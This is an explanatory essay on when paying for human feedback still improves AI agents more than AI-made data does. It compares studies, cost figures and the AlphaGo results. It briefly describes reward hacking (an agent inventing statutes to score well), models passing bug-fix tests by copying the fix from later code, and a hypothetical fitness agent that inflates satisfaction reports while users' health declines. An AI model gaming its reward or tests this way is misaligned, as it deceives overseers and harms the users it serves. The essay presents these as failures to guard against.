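# When human feedback stops paying for itself as AI agents get stronger

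## Human feedback and the signals that can replace it

Human feedback is any signal that people create to train or evaluate an AI model. It includes worked examples, choices between two answers, corrections, grading criteria and checked results. The books and web pages from which a language model first learns to predict text do not count, because people wrote them for other readers. Developers turned to human feedback because most people can recognise a good answer, although nobody could write down a formula for one. People were the only workable source of that judgement for the first language models trained this way.

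A laboratory that wants to know which of two answers is better can pay an expert to read both, or it can now ask a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one human judgement at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a model's judgement at less than a cent. At those prices, $10,000 buys a thousand expert judgements at $10 each, or more than a million from a model.

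Whether an expert is still worth hiring depends on marginal value, which is how much one more unit of a signal improves the agent, given all the signals already in use. An agent here is any model that acts to complete a task, whether it answers a question or spends a day repairing a program. A later section calculates the break-even price for the expert, above which the laboratory would improve the agent more by spending the money on AI-made data.

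### What people supply

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts deliberate feedback by whether the person intends to evaluate the agent's behaviour, instruct the agent, or describe what matters in the task. These three types require different work from the person and carry different amounts of information.

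In a demonstration, a person does the task, for example by writing a model answer, and the agent learns to imitate it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain why demonstrations carry so much information by treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Someone who demonstrates a route has implicitly preferred it to every other possible route, while someone who compares two routes has chosen only between those two. They give the example of a robot that must reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the choice shows that the robot should avoid the rug, but not whether the goal matters. A demonstration shows both. When the reward is a weighted sum of such features, one comparison cuts the set of possible rewards in half, and a demonstration leaves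 fewer still. However, this inference depends on assuming the right set of options, so a demonstration is misleading if the person could not have found the best route.

A preference label is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. It carries at most one bit of information, but telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The label is also purely relative, since, as Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong and the label still records which was less wrong.

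Corrections lie between the two. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as an improved version that a person returns after receiving an imperfect attempt. An editor who rewrites one paragraph of an answer provides a comparison, in which the new version is preferred to the old, and also shows where the fault was.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) require the criteria to be explicit, to have a clear structure, and to divide quality into separate units that different graders can check with the same result. If a tenant asks how to recover a deposit from a landlord, a rubric might require the answer to give the legal deadline for repayment, suggest a written demand before any court claim, and avoid citing laws that don't exist. A score of six out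 of ten would not show which requirement the answer failed. The rubric also applies to every future answer to that prompt, whereas a preference label covers only the two answers the labeller read.

People also write tasks and tests for reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent makes attempts and shifts towards whatever scored well. The agent practises in an RL environment, which is a simulated workplace or task with an automatic grader, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a code repository with a failing test. Each task in the environment consists of an instruction and a grader. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare ones at $20,000. The writer of a task decides which problem deserves practice and what counts as solving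 it, but doesn't judge any particular answer.

Finally, people can evaluate the agent, which need not change it. They grade the trained agent, try to provoke failures, or establish gold labels, which evaluators treat as the truth when they score other labels. The value of evaluation is indirect: a laboratory needs it to tell which of its other purchases helped. Human evaluation and human preference labels are both still used at the frontier. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

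### How RLHF turns choices into training

The best-known use of preference labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first uses the labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the agent against those scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, with people choosing between pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The choices covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip.

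The reward model saves human labour. Reinforcement learning can use thousands of hours of attempts, far more than people could practically watch, so the reward model learns to predict people's choices and scores the attempts they don't see.

Take the tenant's question again. The starting model, which already follows instructions, produces two answers. Answer A recommends a dated letter and then a small claim in court. Answer B recommends changing the locks. A labeller picks A. The reward model has given each answer a number, rA and rB, and the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, converts the two numbers into a predicted choice:

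P(A beats B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

If the scores were 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, the formula would give A only a 43% chance of winning. Since the labeller chose A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, and the adjustment is larger when the formula gave the labeller's choice a lower probability. Once the scores reach 1.0 and −0.1, the predicted chance is 75%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Adding five points to both would leave the predicted chance the same, so a score has no meaning apart from the comparisons behind it. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

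The formula also suggests how a label loses marginal value. If the reward model gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, the labeller's choice provides one bit of information. If the model gives A a 95% chance, and that estimate is accurate, the choice provides about 0.29 bits on average, for the same fee. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose more useful comparisons by fitting several reward models and asking people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. This crude rule made performance worse on some tasks.

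Human feedback reduces everything that influenced the labeller to one number. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, includes among these influences the response's honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the labeller's culture and the interface they used.

During training, the agent writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads these answers, which is a problem because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. If labellers tended to favour confident legal language, the agent can raise its score by citing statutes that do not exist. Scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

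The usual guard is a penalty on drift from the starting model, called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. For each word the agent writes, the training program compares the word's probability under the agent with its probability under the starting model. A word whose probability has risen fourfold, from 10% to 40%, adds the natural logarithm of four, about 1.4, to the drift. The program sums the drift over the whole answer, multiplies it by a weight the developer chooses, and subtracts the result from the reward. Suppose an ordinary answer scores 1.0 with no drift, and a strange one scores 2.0 with a drift of 12. The strange answer nets 0.8 and loses if the weight is 0.1, but it nets 1.4 and wins if the weight is 0.05. A term that penalises departure from a reference in this way is called a regulariser.

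Developers vary this method. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) collect choices in batches of 64 and can update both models after each batch, so the next labels apply to the updated agent's answers. Their penalty pulls the agent towards a moving average of its recent versions. They simulate the human labeller with a larger reward model that others had trained on real human choices.

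### What can stand in for people

AI feedback consists of labels, critiques or scores that a model produces in place of a person. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used it to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to written principles. Then, for each pair of new answers, a model chose the one that better fitted a principle, and those choices trained the reward model. At the time, RLHF typically took tens of thousands of human labels, whereas here people wrote roughly ten principles and a few worked examples. But people also contributed in other ways. Crowdworkers had written prompts to provoke harmful answers, and people still supplied all the labels for helpfulness, including those used to train the initial assistant.

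Human and AI labels differ in their errors as well as their cost. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Collecting more labels reduces noise because different labellers' mistakes offset each other, but it doesn't remove a bias that every label shares, such as a model's consistent preference for long answers.

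A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test, a known answer or a proof checker. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines it as a function that equals 1 when the output is correct and 0 otherwise, and treats it as a rubric with a single criterion. Nobody has to judge individual answers, but people still write many of the problems, reference answers and tests, and they have to stop models from passing the tests by cheating. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a model asked to fix a bug may look up the fix in a later version of the same code, and that closing such loopholes takes many rounds. Tasks also need to be of suitable difficulty, because this kind of training compares attempts at the same task, and the agent learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. A task it never solves may be impossible, and a person has to solve it unaided to show that it isn't.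 A $1,000 task costs 100 times as much as a $10 label, but its test can grade every attempt the agent makes.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself or by attempting tasks it sets itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, without using any human games. People had supplied the rules, which also determine who wins. Tasks outside games seldom have such a rule, so someone has to build a checker for the tasks the agent invents or choose a model to score the agent's attempts.

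A model can also generate labels for itself. In self-distillation, which Lambert describes, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a hint, such as a correct solution from the model's own attempts, and the student learns to give the same answer without the hint. The company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 coding model partly this way. A judging model compared attempts with a list of common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found one of them. People still have to decide what belongs on such a list and provide a way to tell whether a solution is correct.

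As the term is used here, rubrics count as human feedback when an expert writes one for each prompt, but not when a model drafts thousands and another model grades against them.

### Three views, and what "stronger" means

Some people argue that agents will outgrow human feedback because a strong agent learns more from experience and automatic checks than from the judgements of less able people. Others expect human data to become only a regulariser that keeps the agent's behaviour close to human behaviour while other signals teach it skills. The opposing view is that people will stay necessary and may become the bottleneck, because someone has to set the hardest tasks, establish the right answers and decide what the agent should aim for.

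All three claims are about what happens as AI gets stronger, which can mean that the agent in training gets stronger, that the AI labeller does, or both. Bai and colleagues distinguished between the two when they made AI supervision conditional on the supervisor keeping pace with the agent in capability and staying aligned with its makers' goals.

If only the AI labeller improves, the case for human labels weakens. For example, when a company trains a small model on judgements from a much larger one, the AI labels get better and cheaper while the expert's fee stays roughly the same. If only the agent improves, its mistakes become harder for both the expert and the AI labeller to find, and the value of the expert's label depends on which of them first becomes unable to follow the agent's work. If the agent and the labeller improve together, the AI labels are good by any earlier standard, but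 they may contain the same errors the agent makes. A frontier laboratory is in this last position because it has no stronger model to use as a labeller and often has to use the agent itself or a closely related model.

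## How to tell when a human label pays for itself

A laboratory can buy its next data point from a person at a price pH, or from a model at a price pS. Let MH be the marginal value of the human point and MS that of the AI-made one. A dollar buys MH/pH of improvement if it goes to people and MS/pS if it goes to a model, so human data is the better purchase as long as

MH / pH > MS / pS

Rearranging gives MH/MS > pH/pS. The left side is the exchange rate, the number of AI labels that improve the agent as much as one human label. The right side is the price ratio. If one human label improves the agent as much as 20 AI labels, and an AI label costs one cent, the laboratory should buy human labels only if they cost less than 20 cents each.

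The AI label here stands for the best available substitute for a human label. If a dollar spent on writing another unit test would improve the agent more, the human label should be compared with the test instead. The condition determines only which purchase is better. Once further AI labels stop helping, MS is zero and any useful human label is the better purchase, whatever its price, so the laboratory still has to ask whether the improvement is worth the money.

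### Why the average misleads

A laboratory deciding whether to collect one more human data point needs to estimate the value of that point. Training one model on human data and another on AI-made data, then dividing the difference in scores by the number of points, gives only the average value of a human point.

Ashok and May (2025), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured how a model's performance changes as synthetic training examples replace human-written ones. They used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about one. For each human-written example, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a synthetic one from the same text. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different mixes of the two, keeping the total number of examples constant, and tested every version on human-written examples.

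All-synthetic training gave worse results than all-human training on every dataset, but on almost all of them the score fell only slightly until 90% of the data was synthetic, and most of the loss came from replacing the last 10%. On the question-answering dataset CoQA, the score for matching the reference answer's wording was 47.9 with all-human data, 44.5 with 90% synthetic data and 18.2 with all-synthetic data. The total loss was 29.7 points, an average of about 0.3 points for each 1% of the data replaced. The loss per 1% was only about 0.04 points over the first 90% and about 2.6 points over the last 10%. A laboratory that used the average to value human data would overvalue anything beyond the first 10% by a factor of about eight and undervalue the first 10% by a factor of about nine.

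CoQA is an extreme case, and its scores were erratic, falling to 38.7 when half the training data was synthetic before recovering. On QAConv, replacing the last 10% of human data with synthetic data lowered the score by less than five points. But Ashok and May also looked more closely at training sets that were entirely or almost entirely synthetic, using 5,000 examples (500 for the smallest dataset). Replacing just 125 synthetic examples with human ones reliably improved the model. On ROPES, which tests reasoning about cause and effect, the average score over three runs rose from about 60 to 69.

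The sharp drop also appeared when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic data. It did not appear when the model was trained on some fact-checking datasets and tested on another. Accuracy on the unseen dataset WANLI fell steadily from 70.0% with all-human data to 64.4% with all-synthetic data. A few human examples seem to help this much only when they come from the same task as the test, and the model may partly be learning how that dataset's writers phrase things.

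### Measuring the exchange rate

To find the exchange rate, Ashok and May first trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted a curve to their scores:

y = a0 + a1 log(x)

Here x is the number of synthetic points, y is the score, and a0 and a1 are constants that differ for each dataset. They then added 200 human points to a synthetic set and recorded the new score, y*. Solving the equation for x gives the size of the purely synthetic set that would have reached the same score:

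x* = exp((y* − a0) / a1)

Subtracting the number of synthetic points already in the set gives the number that the 200 human points replaced.

Suppose a0 is 50 and a1 is 3, so that a set of 3,000 synthetic points scores 74.0. If adding 200 human points raises the score to 76.0, matching that score with synthetic data alone would take about 5,800 points. The human points were therefore worth about 2,800 synthetic ones, or 14 each. At a score of 77.0, they would have been worth about 5,100, or 26 each. A measurement error of one point can nearly double the exchange rate because the number of synthetic points needed grows exponentially with the score. On this curve, each added synthetic point also raises the score less as the set grows, so that going from 10,000 to 20,000 points adds no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000. An exchange rate therefore holds only for a particular amount of existing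 data.

On WANLI, adding 200 human data points improved performance as much, on average, as adding 17,671 synthetic points, or about 88 synthetic points per human point. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, it took 1,155 synthetic points to match 200 human points, or about 6 per human point. Performance on FEVER was close to its ceiling, where neither kind of data adds much.

### Putting prices on it

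*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of human and AI labels on one task, deciding whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or $0.083 each. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. Before rounding, a human label cost 77 times as much as an AI label.

At those prices, human data narrowly pays for itself on WANLI, where the exchange rate is 88 and the rate needed to break even is 77. It doesn't on FEVER, where the exchange rate is 6. The table shows the same calculation for all four datasets on which Ashok and May measured the exchange rate. The break-even price is the mean exchange rate multiplied by the price of a GPT-5.2 label.

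| Dataset | Synthetic points equal to 200 human points (mean) | Exchange rate, mean | Exchange rate, median | Break-even price of a human point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA | 281,951 | 1,410 | 185 | $1.52 |
| WANLI | 17,671 | 88 | 85 | $0.095 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 87 | 30 | $0.093 |
| FEVER | 1,155 | 6 | 1 | $0.006 |

This only illustrates the method, because the prices and the exchange rates come from different tasks. The crowdworkers answered two yes-or-no questions about an existing comment, whereas a human point in the other study was often a claim or question that someone had to write. The WANLI result is also fragile. A quarter of the measurements on that dataset gave an exchange rate below 49, at which the human label would not pay. On ROPES the verdict depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. The FairyTaleQA figure is too large to take literally, and Ashok and May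 read it as a sign that human data can reach scores that synthetic data alone may never reach. (Their own sentence about prices has the ratio upside down, so the figures here come from their results table.)

### Substitutes and complements

The exchange rate also depends on how the two kinds of data interact. They are substitutes if each AI label lowers the value of the next human label, which happens when the model learns the same thing from both. If they are perfect substitutes, the exchange rate never changes, and the lab should spend its whole budget on whichever costs less for the same improvement.

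Human and AI labels are complements if AI labels make human labels more valuable. Suppose a model has labelled 100,000 answers but consistently misreads one instruction, which makes the labels useless. Fifty human labels reveal the mistake, and the laboratory can correct the rest automatically. Those fifty labels are worth nearly as much as the whole corrected set, though they would be worth very little if there were no AI labels to correct. The laboratory should therefore buy some of both, even if human labels cost a thousand times as much.

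In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on preference labels from public datasets, many of them made by AI, and found evidence that human and AI labelling complement each other. Adding 12 million of these preference pairs unchecked did not improve the results. When AI models alone filtered a sample of the data, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI labeller similar examples that people had already labelled added 0.9 points compared with plain AI labelling, so one human label could improve many AI labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.1-point gain may partly reflect the weakness of the AI judges available at the time.

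AI help made the human labels better too. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, which could be noise. The gain was 1.1 points when people also had AI-written notes on what a good answer required, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. Labels made with all this help probably take longer and cost more, but they could cost several times as much and still be better value.

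AI labels can replace human ones in evaluation only up to a mathematical limit. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often its agent is right, and has n gold labels from people and far more AI judgements. It can average the AI judgements, estimate the AI judge's bias from the answers that have both labels, and subtract that bias. With the best weighting and unlimited AI judgements, the resulting estimate is as precise as one from n/(1 − ρ²) gold labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human and AI scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this at most doubles the effective number of gold labels if the judge is no more accurate than the agent. A thousand gold labels at $10 each can then give the precision of at most two thousand, so the laboratory saves at most $10,000 on labels, however many AI judgements it adds.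 A frontier laboratory usually faces this limit, since it has no stronger model to use as the judge.

### Measurements with newer models

GPT-3.5-Turbo was already an old model when Ashok and May used it, so their exchange rates could be very different today. On the hate-speech task, Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on 3,800 labels from either people or GPT-5.2. The AI labels did about as well as the human labels or slightly better with all four types of classifier, so the exchange rate was around one. Each human label cost 77 times as much as an AI label, so human training labels clearly don't pay for themselves here. Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on the full set of AI labels, which cost $28, than on the human labels, which cost $316.

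The study still relied on people to label the 1,200 test comments, and the researchers wrote the pair of questions that both the crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 answered. When GPT-5.2 instead judged each comment with a single question, classifiers trained on 3,800 of its labels did worse in every case. The classifiers trained on AI labels were also more often confident when they were wrong, which matters if a moderator reviews only the uncertain cases. The researchers didn't train any classifier on both human and AI labels, so the study doesn't show what a few human labels would have added.

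In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost, which is closer to the decision a laboratory faces. They priced a human example at $1.30 and a synthetic one at about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and used an AI judge to compare the models' answers with reference answers. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Human data made little difference at budgets up to $1,000. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

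So human labels never beat synthetic data at equal cost, but adding more synthetic data had stopped improving the model. A laboratory at that plateau can't get a better model by buying more of the same synthetic data. A better generator might raise the plateau, since an 8-billion-parameter model wrote all of the synthetic examples.

The results for human data also show that the logarithmic curve does not always hold. Before any training, the model Qwen 2.5 won 41% of comparisons on summaries. After 230 human examples it won only 20%, so a laboratory that tried just a few hundred would have concluded that human data was harmful. The model needed about 6,000 examples to return to 41%, and it reached 52% at 10,000. Another 2,000 examples cost $2,600 and added one percentage point, so a laboratory that looked only at the overall gain would have kept buying for too long.

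Banerjee and colleagues also found that mixing the two kinds of data did no better than using only the better one, which seems to conflict with the large gains from 125 human data points. But they divided a $13,000 budget so that people supplied roughly 13% to 43% of the helpfulness examples, far more than 2.5%. They put both kinds of data into the same training set and did not use the human labels to guide or correct the AI labeller. It is still unclear whether a small amount of well-chosen human data would raise the synthetic plateau.

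### What changes as models improve

**Label quality.** Better AI labels raise MS and so lower the exchange rate. Once the rate reaches one, a human label pays only if it is cheaper than an AI label. Progress towards that point is uneven. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a study of multilingual text classification, found that human and synthetic data were about equally useful up to 100 examples. After that, human data kept helping while synthetic data stalled. By 400 examples, human data was ahead by up to 5% in languages with plenty of text online and up to 10% in those with less. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) studied a harder task, labelling videos, and reports that replacing any member of a panel of four human annotators with a model significantly reduced agreement within the panel.

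AI labels are not always cheap. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) estimates that they cost from $0.00002 to $0.28 each, depending on the model. At $0.28, a human label that costs $1.30 only has to be as useful as about five AI labels to pay for itself. The prices are almost equal in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), where GPT-5.2 Pro cost about $0.36 per example and crowdworkers cost £0.41 for three people's judgements. A laboratory that moves to a stronger AI labeller may therefore raise both MS and pS, and the human label can become a better purchase if the price rises faster than the quality.

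The price of human labels needs to account for unusable work. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers who judged whether "they" meant one person or several cost $41 per hundred examples, but the researchers had to disregard 23 of the 41 workers. That raises the price to about $93 per hundred usable examples, more than the $69 the researchers paid local students.

As models take over the easy labels, people are left with cases the models get wrong, where a human label is worth more. *RLTHF* (2025) concentrates human labelling on preference pairs whose AI labels are unreliable, but reverses the labels most likely to be wrong without asking a person. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides cases among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and human experts according to how uncertain each case is. It cut labelling costs by 78.5% while keeping errors under a set limit. Targeting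 human labels this way works only if the model's errors cluster in cases that the laboratory can identify. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) lists that clustering among the conditions that determine whether choosing cases for the expensive rater is worthwhile.

Experts can also work on the labelling instructions instead of the labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a little expert input on difficult cases helped models revise their labelling guide, and the revised guide outperformed one that experts wrote by hand.

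The remaining cases also cost more to label. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour, and some labelling tasks take several hours. At that rate, two hours cost $1,000, which would buy more than 900,000 of the GPT-5.2 labels in the hate-speech study. The oncologist can still be worth hiring if the model makes the same mistake every time, because collecting more of the model's labels would not correct that mistake.

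## The view that strong agents outgrow human feedback

An oncologist grading an AI agent's treatment plan has to do it before anyone knows whether the treatment will work. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, the lead researcher on DeepMind's AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, call this "prejudgement" and expect strong agents to outgrow it. They argue that prejudgement limits an agent because the agent can't discover a strategy that the experts undervalue. Basing the reward on what happens to the patient removes that limit.

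A grounded reward is a signal that comes from the agent's environment. A health assistant's reward might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might be the pupil's exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting consequences, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty. A chef's approval of the recipe isn't grounded, because the chef is judging it before anyone has eaten the cake.

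Silver and Sutton also think that useful human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, developers have used most of the high-quality sources that could still improve a strong agent, or soon will. People keep producing text and labels, but on this view a strong agent learns little from each addition. Silver and Sutton don't expect AI-made data to fill the gap either, because any fixed way of generating it will fall behind an improving agent. The plateau that Banerjee and colleagues found with synthetic preference data fits this prediction, though they used one small generator that never improved. Sutton and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, go further in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, calling synthetic data "a big mistake". All three would rely instead on experience, meaning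 data that the agent generates by acting and seeing what happens.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019) makes an older version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson*, which looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds the same sequence in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually a method that relies on search or learning overtakes it by using far more computation. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

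Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. Methods that depend on human insight improve only as fast as people can supply it. The same reasoning applies to labels, since an hour of an expert's time costs about as much as it did last year.

However, Sutton's essay is mostly about knowledge that researchers wrote into programs by hand, which is different from labels on training data. He credits deep learning's later success in speech recognition partly to huge training sets, and people had to transcribe much of the speech in them. So the history shows that learning works better than hand-built rules, but not that agents can do without human feedback.

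### What happened in Go

Go provides more direct evidence, because DeepMind built strong programs both with and without human games. The first AlphaGo had one neural network that learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play, and another that learned to estimate which side would win. The program used both to search through possible continuations. In March 2016 a version called AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

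*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play instead of human games. A single network took a position as input and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner. Before each move, the program simulated 1,600 continuations, and this search usually chose a stronger move than the network would have alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, so the network always had stronger play to learn from.

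In three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, or about 19 a second. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 in a match after 72 hours. That score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added roughly 600 Elo points. A 200-point lead means winning three games out of four.

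To compare the two kinds of training more fairly, the researchers trained an identical network to predict moves from a database of amateur games. It was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network was still better at predicting moves in professional games, getting 54.3% right against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network, even though it was worse at playing Go. AlphaGo Zero's network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (The paper's text reverses the result for winners, so these figures come from its tables.)

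Human games help early because random play is so bad that its results give little information about which moves are good. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was still capturing stones greedily, like a beginner. It learned "ladders", a capturing sequence that people learn early, only much later in training. A network trained to copy human moves picks up these basics right away. But this training penalizes every departure from the human move, even when the new move is better. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and eventually chose previously unknown variations over them, a choice that training on human moves would have discouraged.

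Human games also saved little training time. According to Silver and colleagues, learning without them took just a few more hours and produced a much stronger player. A laboratory with enough computing power would therefore have had little reason to pay for a new collection of expert games.

Another program, AlphaGo Master, shows that an agent can start from human data and still far surpass people, provided that it goes on to learn by something other than imitation. Master used the same learning method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. Master also relied on features that people had designed by hand, so the match doesn't show how much of its disadvantage came from the human games.

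DeepMind then applied the approach to other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), gave the program AlphaZero only the rules of each game. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after two. Strong players and programmers had tuned by hand how Stockfish evaluated positions. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the fully trained AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. But DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the practice games.

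### From Go to other work

To extend the lesson of Go to AI agents in general, its supporters need three premises:

1. Most tasks have measurable outcomes that can provide the reward.
2. Experience is cheaper than expert judgement, and more computing power buys more of it.
3. People can't reward what they don't recognise as good.

If all three hold, the marginal value of a human label falls as the agent approaches the labeller's ability. It can become negative, because a labeller who marks down the better answer teaches the agent to avoid it. Such a label would not be worth collecting even if it were free, so this view is more radical than the case for cheap AI labels, which depends on human labels costing more than AI ones.

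The Go results don't test the claim about recognition, because the human-trained network learned by copying people's moves, and nobody graded the moves it made itself. Preference labels should have a higher ceiling than demonstrations, since judging an answer is easier than writing one. That ceiling matters most when quality becomes visible only later. For example, a professional Go player asked to grade one of AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences might well have called it a mistake, because its merit showed only in the games it helped to win.

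Whether experience is easier to get than human feedback depends on how quickly the outcome arrives. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with an automatic proof checker, or about a thousand for each human proof. With a checker available, a program can easily generate far more experience than people provide. AlphaProof may still have needed the human proofs to start finding its own.

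A cancer treatment has no such checker. Silver and Sutton concede that the time needed for real-world actions, such as trials of a new drug, may slow AI progress. Until trial results arrive, an oncologist's opinion may be the best signal available, however capable the agent is. Human prejudgement should therefore stay useful longest in fields where outcomes take a long time to observe.

### Who sets the goal

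An obvious objection is that Go, unlike most work, comes with its goal and rules. Silver and colleagues list what they gave AlphaGo Zero, including the legal moves, an exact way to simulate the result of each move and a rule for scoring the final position. Even the scoring took some thought, because the usual human rules are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. The researchers therefore used a more formal rule during training.

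Go also makes it easy to keep practice at a suitable difficulty. Every game has a winner, even between two random players, and equally strong opponents each win about half the time. But an agent that writes code at random will almost never pass a test. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, did start by learning from human games.

Silver and Sutton accept much of this. They write that earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered simulations with precisely defined rewards but not open-ended problems, and that language models gained their breadth from human data. They think it is now easier for agents to work outside simulations, because they can act through ordinary computer interfaces, and to find rewards there, because the world is full of signals such as costs, error rates and exam results. They see methods that reward a language model for correct answers, like those the Chinese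 company DeepSeek has used, as an early sign of the change.

Silver and Sutton propose setting the agent's goal with a reward that is itself learned. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve their fitness. A neural network turns that request into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the agent learns to raise the score. If the user later reports feeling exhausted, the system adjusts the network, perhaps by giving more weight to sleep. The user's satisfaction is the overall objective, while the measured signals guide the agent from day to day. Silver and Sutton conclude that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning".

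This reply narrows their claim considerably. A satisfaction report that a user gives on purpose is human feedback, so they expect agents to outgrow only expert grading of individual actions. The remaining feedback could be extremely valuable, because one correction to the reward changes what the agent learns from all its later experience. Human feedback and experience would then be complements, in the sense used in the previous section.

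The proposal is weakest when the agent understands the task much better than its user. A fitness agent might learn that encouraging messages improve satisfaction reports even while the user's health gets worse, and the user can correct only the problems they notice. Human judgement is then a limit again, because the user is supposed to steer the agent. Silver and Sutton answer that people can adjust a bad reward when signs of trouble appear, as managers change targets that employees have learned to game, but they admit that this doesn't guarantee alignment.

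Some supporters want to remove human data altogether. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to use "no pre-training" and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. The case against human feedback doesn't require going that far, since a laboratory could stop buying labels and still train its models on books and web pages. The approach is also far from proven. Hu (2026) reports in *AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton told a Shanghai audience in July 2026 that researchers can't yet build the architecture he proposes, and that artificial general intelligence may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

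### What it would mean for spending

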